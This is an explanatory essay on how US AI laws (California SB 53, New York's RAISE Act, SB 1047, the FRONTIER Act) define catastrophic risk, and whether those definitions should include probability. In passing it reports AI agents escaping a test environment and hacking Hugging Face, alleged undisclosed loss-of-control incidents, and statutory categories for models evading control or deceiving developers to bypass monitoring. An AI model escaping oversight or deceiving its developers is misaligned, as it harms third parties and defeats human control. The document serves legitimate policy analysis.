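# How AI law defines catastrophic risk, and whether the definition should include probability

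## What a legal definition of catastrophic risk has to do

In AI law, "catastrophic risk" means the danger that a very capable AI model will contribute to large-scale harm, such as by helping someone prepare a biological attack or by carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised. Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws about this danger since 2025. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares these laws. The European Union also regulates such models, but uses the term "systemic risk", which covers a wider set of harms.

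Anyone who drafts a law on catastrophic AI risk has to decide how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that all current US state bills of this kind set high thresholds, from more than 50 to more than 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage. Drafters have mostly described the likelihood of harm with words such as "foreseeable". Whether the definition should also give a numerical probability is unsettled, and the choice affects which dangers the law covers.

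### Who has to comply

These laws apply to very few companies. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Most of the heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. (AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).) The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations.

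A computing limit is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of danger. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and would use it only as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, whose models at the time fell below California's limit, although US government testers had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The limit determines which companies have duties, but the law also needs a definition of catastrophic risk to specify which of the things that could go wrong with a model those duties cover.

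### What hangs on the definition

SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk" in nearly every important duty it imposes. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document setting out how it assesses, manages and reduces catastrophic risks. (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published such documents voluntarily.) When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessments for models it uses internally, normally every three months. If a catastrophic risk results in harm, the developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements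 about catastrophic risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

The scope of all these duties depends on the definition. If a danger falls outside it, the developer can legally omit that danger from the framework, the release report and the quarterly summary.

California mainly requires disclosure. Other proposals would go further, which makes the definition more important. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 US senators were debating a "duty of care" for AI developers, under which the commerce secretary could request proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. News of a draft bill from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, came a month later.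 According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), officials could keep a model off the market or restrict its use only where they could point to a foreseeable, imminent risk that it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The government could not use a bill like that to stop a danger outside the definition.

### Severity and likelihood

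In everyday speech a "risk" can be the bad thing itself or the chance of it. Safety engineers mean both together. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take their definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards, which describes risk by the probability of harm to people and its severity. EU law has the same two halves: the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which come from the EU AI Act, combine the probability that harm occurs with how severe it is. ("Likelihood" and "probability" mean the same thing in this field.)

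Severity and likelihood can each be a number, a range or a word. Severity might be "60 deaths", "10,000 to 100,000 deaths" or "severe"; likelihood might be "2% a year", "1 to 5%" or "likely". American drafters have so far chosen a number for severity and a word for likelihood.

The companies' own frameworks also tend to focus more on how severe a harm could be than on how likely it is. Most use capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as being able to give real help in making a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies setting these thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and seldom asked how likely that was. They warned that this can make a threshold too strict, since would-be attackers may have no access to the model and society may have strengthened its defences.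 Ziosi and colleagues still found the problem two years later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 0% on whether it stated the risk it would tolerate as a numerical severity multiplied by a numerical probability. The framework described severe harm as thousands of people dead or injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but the paper called this vague and noted that the framework set no tolerance for any specific risk.

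### Four ways to draft it

The simplest definition uses only an impact threshold, a minimum size of harm, and includes any event that reaches it, however unlikely. Drafters then don't have to argue about probabilities. But almost any powerful model could contribute to some event with 50 deaths through a long enough chain of unlikely events.

Most drafters add a likelihood qualifier, a word that rules out far-fetched cases. SB 53 uses two and covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk. The developer has to decide which risks meet that description, and a regulator or court may later disagree.

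A probability threshold serves the same purpose but uses a number. For example, the definition might cover any event that would cause more than 50 deaths and has at least a 1% chance of happening in a given year. The rule has to state the period, because 1% a year is a much higher threshold than 1% a decade. An event must meet the harm and probability thresholds separately, so one with a 0.9% annual chance is excluded however many people it would kill.

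Expected harm does allow that kind of compensation. It is the sum, over everything that might happen, of the probability of each outcome times its harm:

E[H] = Σ pᵢ × hᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i over the chosen period and hᵢ is the harm if it happens. Suppose a model has a 2% chance each year of causing an event that kills 60 people and a 0.1% chance of causing one that kills 5,000. Its expected harm is 0.02 × 60 + 0.001 × 5,000, or 6.2 deaths a year. For harms that recur many times a year, the expected number of occurrences replaces pᵢ. All the harms have to be in the same unit, which is easy if the law counts only deaths and much harder if it also counts injuries and dollars.

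A drafter who chooses expected harm would set a limit on E[H], say 10 deaths a year. A 10% chance of 100 deaths, a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 0.01% chance of 100,000 deaths are all exactly at that limit. The limit needs no minimum size for any single event, although a drafter could add one.

### Three models compared

Three hypothetical models show how much the results of these drafting choices can differ. Model A has a 2% chance each year of contributing to an event that kills 60 people. Model B has a 0.01% chance each year of contributing to an event that kills a million. Model C contributes to 200 deaths a year, each in a separate incident, but never to a disaster.

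| Model | What could happen in a year | Expected deaths a year | More than 50 deaths in one event | More than 50 deaths, and at least 1% a year | More than 10 expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% chance of 60 deaths | 1.2 | Caught | Caught | Not caught |
| B | 0.01% chance of 1,000,000 deaths | 100 | Caught | Not caught | Caught |
| C | 200 single deaths | 200 | Not caught | Not caught | Caught |

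The 50-death floor alone covers A and B. Adding the 1% threshold excludes B, the only one of the three that could kill a million people. The expected-harm limit covers B and C but not A. The table has no column for a floor with a word such as "foreseeable" because nobody can compute the result. A would probably count, B might or might not, and C would not because its deaths happen one at a time.

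The cut-offs matter as well as the form of the definition. A probability threshold of 0.01% would include model B again, and an expected-harm limit of one death a year would include all three models.

An average can also hide how deaths would be spread over time. Over a century at these rates, model A would contribute to about two events and 120 deaths, and model C to 20,000 deaths. Model B has 100 expected deaths a year, but no actual year would have that number. Its event has roughly a 1% chance of happening during the century, so the most likely total is zero.

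### Scope and standard

A number in a law on catastrophic risk can set either the law's scope, meaning which risks it covers, or its standard, meaning how much of such a risk is acceptable. For example, a fire code's scope might be buildings above six storeys, and its standard might be that everyone inside can get out within ten minutes.

Koessler and colleagues distinguish the "type" of risk from its "level", and they put the type first, because a limit means little until people know what it covers. In their example, American regulators of rocket launches used to limit the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast to 30 in a million each. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The new limit was more than three times as high but about as strict, because it covered three dangers instead of one.

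The EU's code of practice for AI separates identifying a risk from deciding whether it is acceptable. Companies can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose working group chairs included Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, to demonstrate that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories identify the systemic risks from a model, analyse them, and then decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the company adds safeguards and repeats the steps. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose the acceptable level themselves but must fix it in advance, so that they cannot loosen it when a release is at stake. SB 53 also leaves the standard to the developer. It defines the risks and requires companies to publish how they handle them, but it sets no maximum acceptable level of risk.

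Model B shows why it matters whether a probability threshold is part of the scope or the standard. If 1% a year is part of the scope, B is out of scope, and its developer need not assess or disclose the million-death scenario. If the scope is the 50-death floor and 1% a year is the standard, the developer has to assess B and publish a summary. It may then release the model, since 0.01% is well under the limit, but outsiders know about the scenario and can dispute the estimate.

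Putting a probability into the scope is also circular. The scope is supposed to trigger the assessment, but somebody has to assess model B to learn that its chance is 0.01% and not 2%. A drafter could answer that a rough first look is enough to decide scope, and that the careful estimate can follow. The European code comes close to this. Companies list candidate risks and consider their nature and sources before they estimate anything, and some listed risks always go forward to analysis.

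Under Anthropic's draft bill, as CNA describes it, whoever decides that a risk is foreseeable, imminent and large enough has also decided that the government may block the model.

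## Setting the size of the harm

New York adopted the wording of the catastrophic risk definition in California's SB 53, including its two numbers, and Anthropic's draft federal bill uses the same figures, as Kyrylenko reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (2026). California's legislators now want to change the casualty figure.

### California's definition, clause by clause

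In the text AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" either to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage and loss. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", a condition on likelihood that has its own difficulties. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three listed things. The law excludes a few kinds of harm.

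The casualty figure combines deaths and serious injuries. An attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would reach it, although journalists and the legislature's own analysts often shorten the test to "50 deaths". SB 53 does not define "serious injury", so a court might have to decide whether a broken leg qualifies.

Property can be tangible or intangible, so it probably includes trade secrets as well as buildings. A fall in the value of shares does not count. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its September analysis of the bill, listed that exemption among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. It is less clear whether lost income counts. A cyberattack that closes a port for two weeks might cost shippers a billion dollars without destroying that much property.

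A developer can contribute to the harm through its "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. The definition therefore covers a model that the company uses only internally, and one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are stored where thieves could copy them.

"Materially contribute" means that the model need not be the main cause. If a terrorist group already had a laboratory and a pathogen, and a model solved the one step the group could not, that would probably count as a material contribution. The first version of New York's RAISE Act set a stricter test for causation. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* says that it would have required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor" in it. The amended Act has neither phrase.

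The final law's "single incident" wording is much narrower than that of a July 2025 draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also analysed. The draft covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Suppose an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by itself, runs a fraud that takes $2,000 from each of 600,000 people, or $1.2 billion in total. This is plainly one scheme under the July wording, but under the final wording the developer can argue that it is 600,000 incidents of $2,000 each, because the law does not define "incident".

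The model must also have caused the harm in one of three ways, often called pathways:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

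Under the statute, a catastrophic risk must meet two conditions, one for the size of the harm and one for the pathway. A model that could evade its developer's control meets both only if losing control of it could hurt more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer lists the conditions as alternatives, which is broader than the statute because it would make any such model a catastrophic risk.

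The pathways exclude some very large harms. If a person uses a model to plan and carry out an attack on a power grid, the second pathway doesn't cover it, however many people die, because the attack has human oversight. The July draft would have covered it, because its list of "dangerous capabilities" included conducting or assisting in a cyberattack. Neither version covers help with conventional explosives, or errors made without ill intent, such as a model giving a grid operator disastrously wrong advice.

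Of the three exclusions, the one for public information matters most. A developer can disregard the risk from information that a model outputs if substantially similar information is already publicly available from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model of any size). This is a rough test of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what would exist without it. Because the other source cannot be a foundation model, a developer cannot disregard a risk just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The second exclusion is for lawful activity of the federal government, such as a lawful military operation that uses a model. The third is for harm caused by a model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This seems to repeat a requirement in the main definition.

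### Where the numbers came from

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill, sets no numerical threshold for harm. It covers pandemics, asteroid impacts, nuclear war and emerging technologies. The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", which is far beyond an incident with 51 casualties. It also directs federal officials to gather expert estimates of how likely such events are, separately from estimates of how bad they would be. The Act gave this work to government agencies. No company had to judge whether it was complying, so the vague definition did little harm.

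SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in 2024, would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It defined that harm as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, but did not specify how many casualties were "mass". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

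Wiener's next bill, SB 53, replaced "mass casualties" with a specific number of people and doubled the dollar figure. That number fell by half during the summer of 2025.

| Law or bill | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Over what |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Varied with the type of harm |
| RAISE Act, as first passed (June 2025) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Not limited to one incident |
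| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53, as enacted (September 2025) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident |
| RAISE Act, as amended (signed December 2025) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Gluck describes the two laws' definitions of catastrophic risk as identical. Illinois also used SB 53 as a blueprint for its law, SB 315, according to *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), a CalMatters story in Lost Coast Outpost.

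The public record contains very little reasoning for any of these figures. SB 53 opens with 16 legislative findings on why California wants more transparency from AI companies, but none gives a reason for choosing 50 people or $1 billion. The committee's September summary lists 13 ways legislators had narrowed the bill since the committee last considered it, including dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The list leaves out the halving of the casualty figure because that change widened the bill, and the summary does not explain it. Legislators may have made the change in exchange for the narrower pathways, but that is a guess.

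The drafters also seem to have chosen the casualty and damage thresholds as round numbers that sounded serious, rather than deriving them from a common scale of harm. At 100 people and $1 billion, the law effectively equated one casualty with $10 million in damage. When the casualty threshold fell to 50 and the damage threshold stayed the same, that figure doubled to $20 million. If the drafters had used a common scale, they would presumably have changed both thresholds together.

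The threshold may hardly matter for the worst dangers. A contagious pathogen could infect nobody or kill thousands, so a model that could help someone release one is in scope whether the threshold is 50, 100 or 500 people. The threshold matters more for smaller, better contained events, such as an attack on one chemical plant, and for deciding after an accident whether the company had to report it.

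SB 53 has no routine way to revise the figures. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not the definition of "catastrophic risk". Unless the legislature amends the figures, inflation will slowly lower the $1 billion figure in real terms, while the casualty figure will stay the same.

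### The case for an impact threshold alone

If a drafter deleted "foreseeable and material" from SB 53 and kept only the size of the harm, developers would no longer have to forecast how likely a disaster was. They would still have to work out what a model could help someone do, but testing can answer much of that. For example, a company can test whether a model can guide a novice through a step in making a toxin. It cannot test how many people want to make one, whether they will choose this model, or whether the police will catch them first, and the probability of a disaster depends on those facts.

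Leaving likelihood out also removes an easy objection to the law. In 2024 eight members of Congress from California called the concerns behind SB 1047 "hypothetical" in a letter to Newsom, as Pho recounted in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). In July 2026, less than two years after Newsom vetoed the bill, agents built by OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack was far from a catastrophe, but a law that covered only dangers that had already occurred would not have covered AI agents escaping and attacking another company until after it happened.

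A claim about the size of a harm is also easier to refute than a claim about its probability. Suppose a developer puts the annual chance of a disaster at 0.1%, and the disaster happens the next year. The developer can reply that it was unlucky, and one event is too little to prove otherwise. If the developer had instead claimed that the worst case was 20 casualties, and 300 people died, the claim would clearly be wrong. This matters because the company making the estimate usually has most of the evidence and wants to release the model. A company can understate severity too, but a disaster is more likely to expose the error.

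After an event, investigators can count the dead and injured and add up the damage. People may disagree about which losses an attack caused, and someone would still have to show that the model materially contributed. But both questions are about past events, and courts answer similar ones in ordinary accident cases.

A definition based on the size of the harm also covers rare disasters, including model B's million-death scenario from the earlier comparison. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes a related argument that if governments wait for stronger evidence of a danger, the danger may arrive too suddenly for them to respond. The committee that analysed SB 53 in July 2025 quoted this argument.

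### What an impact threshold misses

The most obvious fault is that the rule treats remote and likely dangers alike. Suppose two models could each contribute to an attack that kills 1,000 people, and the chance is 5% a year for one and one in ten million a year for the other. The first danger is 500,000 times as likely, but both have the same legal status. If developers only have to write a paragraph about each danger, this adds little work. The problem is more serious if they have to test for every danger on the list or build defences against it, because work on the unlikely attack leaves less time for the likely one.

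As a supporter of the rule could point out, the pathways already exclude most far-fetched cases. If a model helps write a novel that inspires a reader to build a bomb years later, the model has not given expert-level help with a weapon. But the pathways are defined by type of danger, and a single type can include both likely and extremely unlikely examples.

SB 53's definition also has a sharp cutoff. It excludes an incident that seriously injures 50 people and does exactly $1 billion in damage, because neither figure exceeds its threshold and the law does not add them together, but one more injury would bring the incident in. Any numerical threshold has this problem, including one for probability. The problem is worse after an accident, when the company has a count and a reason to want it low, than beforehand, when no sensible forecast distinguishes 50 casualties from 51. A drafter could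 reduce it by requiring more as the harm grows, such as a short report for an incident that hurts five people and a full investigation for one that hurts 50.

Harm that accumulates gradually is the hardest to fit into a definition of catastrophic risk. A 50-casualty floor excludes model C because its deaths happen one at a time, even though they far outnumber those expected from model A. One defence of the floor is that other law already deals with this kind of harm. Families can sue over individual deaths, prosecutors can pursue fraud, and regulators can act on data from a steady run of accidents. A catastrophe may leave no chance to learn from the first case. That is a decent reason for a law on catastrophic risk to concentrate on single large events, provided that other authorities are in fact monitoring the small ones.

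### Were the 2026 incidents reportable?

The Hugging Face attack was the first prominent test of SB 53's reporting rules. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that it was the first very big example of an AI system breaking out and doing things its creator had not intended. State officials concluded that the attack did not meet the law's threshold for a report, according to Pho. Three months later, the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that had analysed SB 53, wrote that it was unclear whether this attack or any other incident of the past year had to be reported. The statement appears on a web page about a new bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

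SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and it recognises four kinds:

- Someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

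Reports of the Hugging Face attack mention no injuries, which seems to rule out the entries on stolen weights and loss of control. The entry on catastrophic risk depends on the 50-person and $1 billion floor, and it would stretch the wording to argue that a small harm counts because the same failure could have caused a huge one. The deception entry is the most likely to cover the attack, but somebody would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, that the test they escaped from was not designed to provoke such behaviour, and that the episode revealed a greater risk of a catastrophe as the law defines it. The officials' conclusion therefore looks like the more natural reading, though the deception entry leaves room for Bauer-Kahan's doubt.

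The July 2025 draft would probably have covered the 2026 incidents. It counted a loss of control that caused damage to "rights in money or property", with no minimum amount, and it counted a model's deception of its developer without requiring proof of increased catastrophic risk. By September the sponsors had narrowed several kinds of incident to those that result in actual harm. These amendments did more to exclude the 2026 incidents than the 50-person threshold did, although the threshold has attracted more attention.

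Because companies have no clear duty to report, the public has had to rely on what they choose to disclose, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan complains. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 the month after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). On November 16, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the suit alleges at least 80 undisclosed loss-of-control incidents, some of which involved access to personal information. The suit claims public nuisance and unfair competition, neither of which requires a minimum number of casualties.

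A catastrophe threshold is a poor trigger for incident reports because reports are useful mainly for revealing weaknesses before something terrible happens. The government would hardly need a report to learn of an incident with more than 50 casualties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy and calls on California to ensure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents. A law can set a much lower threshold for the events companies must report than for the risks they must plan for.

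### Lowering the floor to one

On December 7, 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1), which would amend SB 53. According to Lost Coast Outpost, AB 1 would lower the casualty threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. Bauer-Kahan said that models had advanced faster than legislators expected. Wiener supports amending the law and told CalMatters that more companies should have to write safety plans and report incidents.

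The lower figure would not have made the Hugging Face attack reportable, since nobody appears to have been hurt. AB 1 separately expands the list of critical safety incidents to include the summer's loss-of-control incidents. Companies would have to report these to the government within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. So the bill could solve the reporting problem without lowering the harm threshold.

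What the lower floor changes is the set of risks that developers must assess, and AB 1 would require that assessment before a company uses a model internally as well as before release. Since the definition gives no probability, the change could be very large. Suppose people give an AI agent a billion tasks in a year, and each task independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of contributing to somebody's serious injury. The chance of at least one such injury during the year is

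1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 63%

With a hundred million tasks, the chance that an agent hurts someone is still about 10%. An agent can be extremely safe on each task and still be likely to hurt someone because people use it so much. Heavy use does not make it likely to meet the current threshold in the same way, because separate injuries do not add up to one incident with more than 50 casualties.

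With a floor of one, almost every popular model could meet the size test. Models A, B and C would all be in scope, provided the deaths they caused came through a listed pathway. Adding a word such as "foreseeable" would not exclude many models, because when millions of people use a product every day, a serious injury to one of them is easy to foresee.

The pathways would mostly determine which risks count as catastrophic, so it matters a great deal whether AB 1 keeps them. *RTFB* ("read the bill"), a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), reports that AB 1 would add recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving their successors with little human help) as a catastrophic risk and lower the computing threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 operations to 10^25. The commentary has a separate heading for "dangerous capability", the term that the July 2025 draft of SB 53 used for its list of pathways.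 The heading suggests that AB 1 keeps some such list, but it doesn't show what the list contains or whether every catastrophic risk must involve an item on it.

If the pathways remain as a condition, the definition is broad but coherent. The law would cover any serious injury that a model might cause by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a crime unsupervised or escaping control. It would apply, for example, if an agent disabled one clinic's computers on its own initiative and a patient came to serious harm as a result. The same kind of failure could be a catastrophe with a larger target, so there is a good case for making developers look for it, even though most people would not call the clinic case a catastrophe. The law would still not cover the fraud against 600,000 people, because stealing money does not injure anyone and each theft is small.

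If the definition dropped the pathways, it would cover ordinary product accidents, such as a model giving one person wrong advice about a medicine. Developers would have to include these in the same assessment as engineered pandemics, and readers might have to search a long list of small dangers for the large ones. A stated probability could shorten that list, but as the 63% figure shows, it would need to account for the number of users, because a 1% annual threshold would exclude hardly any injuries from a model that people use a billion times a year.

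## Describing likelihood in words

Most definitions of catastrophic risk limit likelihood without giving a number. CSIS compares American bills by the casualties and damage they require, which leaves out these limits. SB 53 covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, its predecessor, SB 1047, used "unreasonable risk", and recent federal proposals use "imminent". None of these texts gives a probability, so the required likelihood depends on how a developer, an official or a judge interprets the wording.

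### "Foreseeable and material"

SB 53 does not define "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary negligence law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position would have expected that something like it could happen, even if it was unlikely. House fires are foreseeable, although very few houses burn down in a given year. The findings at the start of SB 53, in AGORA's copy, name AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as concerns. A developer would struggle to argue that these were unforeseeable, even if it put the annual chance at one in a million.

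Only the word "material" is then left to exclude remote risks. It might mean "more than trivial", which could include a 0.01% annual chance of mass deaths. It might instead mean "large enough to affect a decision", and a company could argue that no risk below 1% affects its decisions. SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours a lower threshold but doesn't specify one.

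The developer is the first to decide what counts as a "material" risk. Its frontier AI framework describes the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not prescribe those thresholds. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties if a company appears to have read "material" too narrowly, and a court would then decide. The company has a defence if it made a false statement about catastrophic risk in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A vague word like "material" makes it easier to show that a narrow reading was reasonable.

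Employees also have to interpret the phrase. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. An engineer who wants that protection has to judge whether the risk is foreseeable and material, and then whether the danger is specific and substantial. The engineer can instead report a violation of the law, but that may raise the same question.

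The phrase could affect reporting after a disaster. One kind of reportable incident is harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk must by definition be foreseeable. If a model caused 200 deaths in a way nobody had imagined, its developer could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialised. A court might well reject such an odd result, and the developer might have to report the deaths as a loss of control anyway. Drafters could avoid the problem by leaving likelihood out of the definition of an incident, since the harm has already happened by then.

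The phrase has spread beyond California. The amended version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains it, as does the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte that would apply nationwide.

### "Unreasonable risk"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have barred a model's release if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but it did not define that phrase. An unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* called it a common legal standard and defined it circularly, as a risk "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable".

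In negligence law, whether a risk is unreasonable depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, and on the burden of preventing it, a comparison that Judge Learned Hand expressed as a formula. No single probability can therefore separate reasonable risks from unreasonable ones. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of helping someone kill 100 people. If a $50,000 filter would remove most of that danger, releasing the model without the filter looks unreasonable. If the only remedy is to withdraw a model that hospitals use to save thousands of lives, the same 0.1% chance might be acceptable.

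The FRONTIER Act contains a similar comparison. Under the bill, independent organisations would check whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A level is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. The bill uses this test as a standard, while "foreseeable and material" still determines which risks are in scope.

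SB 1047 listed four factors that courts could consider when judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety plan, how faithfully it had followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. All four concern the developer's conduct, so a court could have found that a company was careful without deciding how likely a disaster was. The comparison with similar developers would also have been little use if the whole industry was careless.

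Opponents of the bill read its wording as far stricter than it was. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* describes a common complaint that developers would have to guarantee that no possible use of a model could cause catastrophic harm. At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance", which it expressly distinguished from full or practical certainty. Legislators later replaced this with "reasonable care", and Brookings thinks the misreading probably contributed to the change.

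The first version of New York's RAISE Act had the same kind of ban. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that it gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to determine which risks were unreasonable. The objection is only partly right, because the attorney general would have chosen whom to sue, and a threatened lawsuit can delay a release, but a court would have made the final decision. The amendments removed both the ban and the phrase.

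### "Probable consequence"

"Probable" sounds like the most demanding of these words, because in everyday speech it means more than 50% likely. Almost no AI disaster scenario would meet that test, since most people who use a model don't want to attack anyone. Lawyers sometimes use "probable consequence" more loosely, to mean a result that a sensible person would have anticipated, and the likelihood of such a result could be well below 50%.

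In the first RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the phrase was a condition only on harm inflicted by another person, such as a terrorist who used a model to make a weapon. That person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of what the developer did. If a model attacked a hospital network by itself, nobody would have had to show that the attack was probable. Gluck and the Future of Privacy Forum, however, present the phrase as a condition on all harm under the bill.

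Both comparisons also reverse another part of the condition. They describe it as requiring that the developer could not reasonably have prevented the harm, but the bill required that the conduct could have been reasonably prevented or mitigated through a better design, security measures or safety protocols. The bill's wording makes more sense because it holds developers responsible for misuse they had a realistic way to stop.

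The phrase was part of a rule about causation, which normally matters after someone has been hurt. But the bill also required developers to judge, before release, whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To do that, they would have had to predict whether a court would later call a terrorist's conduct a probable consequence of the release.

### "Imminent"

"Imminent" is mainly about time. Most people wouldn't call a 90% chance of disaster in ten years imminent, but they might use the word for a 5% chance tonight. SB 53 uses the word to define which incidents must be reported within 24 hours. SB 1047 would have used it to define when the state could seek its largest penalties for a violation that had not yet hurt anyone.

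The word "imminent" matters far more in the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary restrict or suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the harm need not be expected soon. If a model already on sale has a 0.5% chance each year of contributing to a massacre, and that chance is high enough to be material, the risk is present today. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless, because it would cover nearly every catastrophic risk from a released model.

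Environmental lawyers have had a similar argument. The main American waste law lets the government act against an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. Trilling (1981) reported that the government had alleged this in 59 of the 61 civil suits it had filed under the law. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court explained that the threat must already exist, although its effects may come later. If courts took the same approach to AI, the theft of a dangerous model could be an imminent risk even if the thieves needed two years to build a weapon.

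The bill is fairly clear that the secretary decides. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary could issue a provisional 45-day order on a preliminary determination. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to the federal courts in Washington. These steps limit how long a bad decision would last, but they include no probability for the secretary to apply.

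### How courts weigh probability and severity

Two American cases, one about a company merger and the other about leaded petrol, show how judges can handle likelihood without setting a number.

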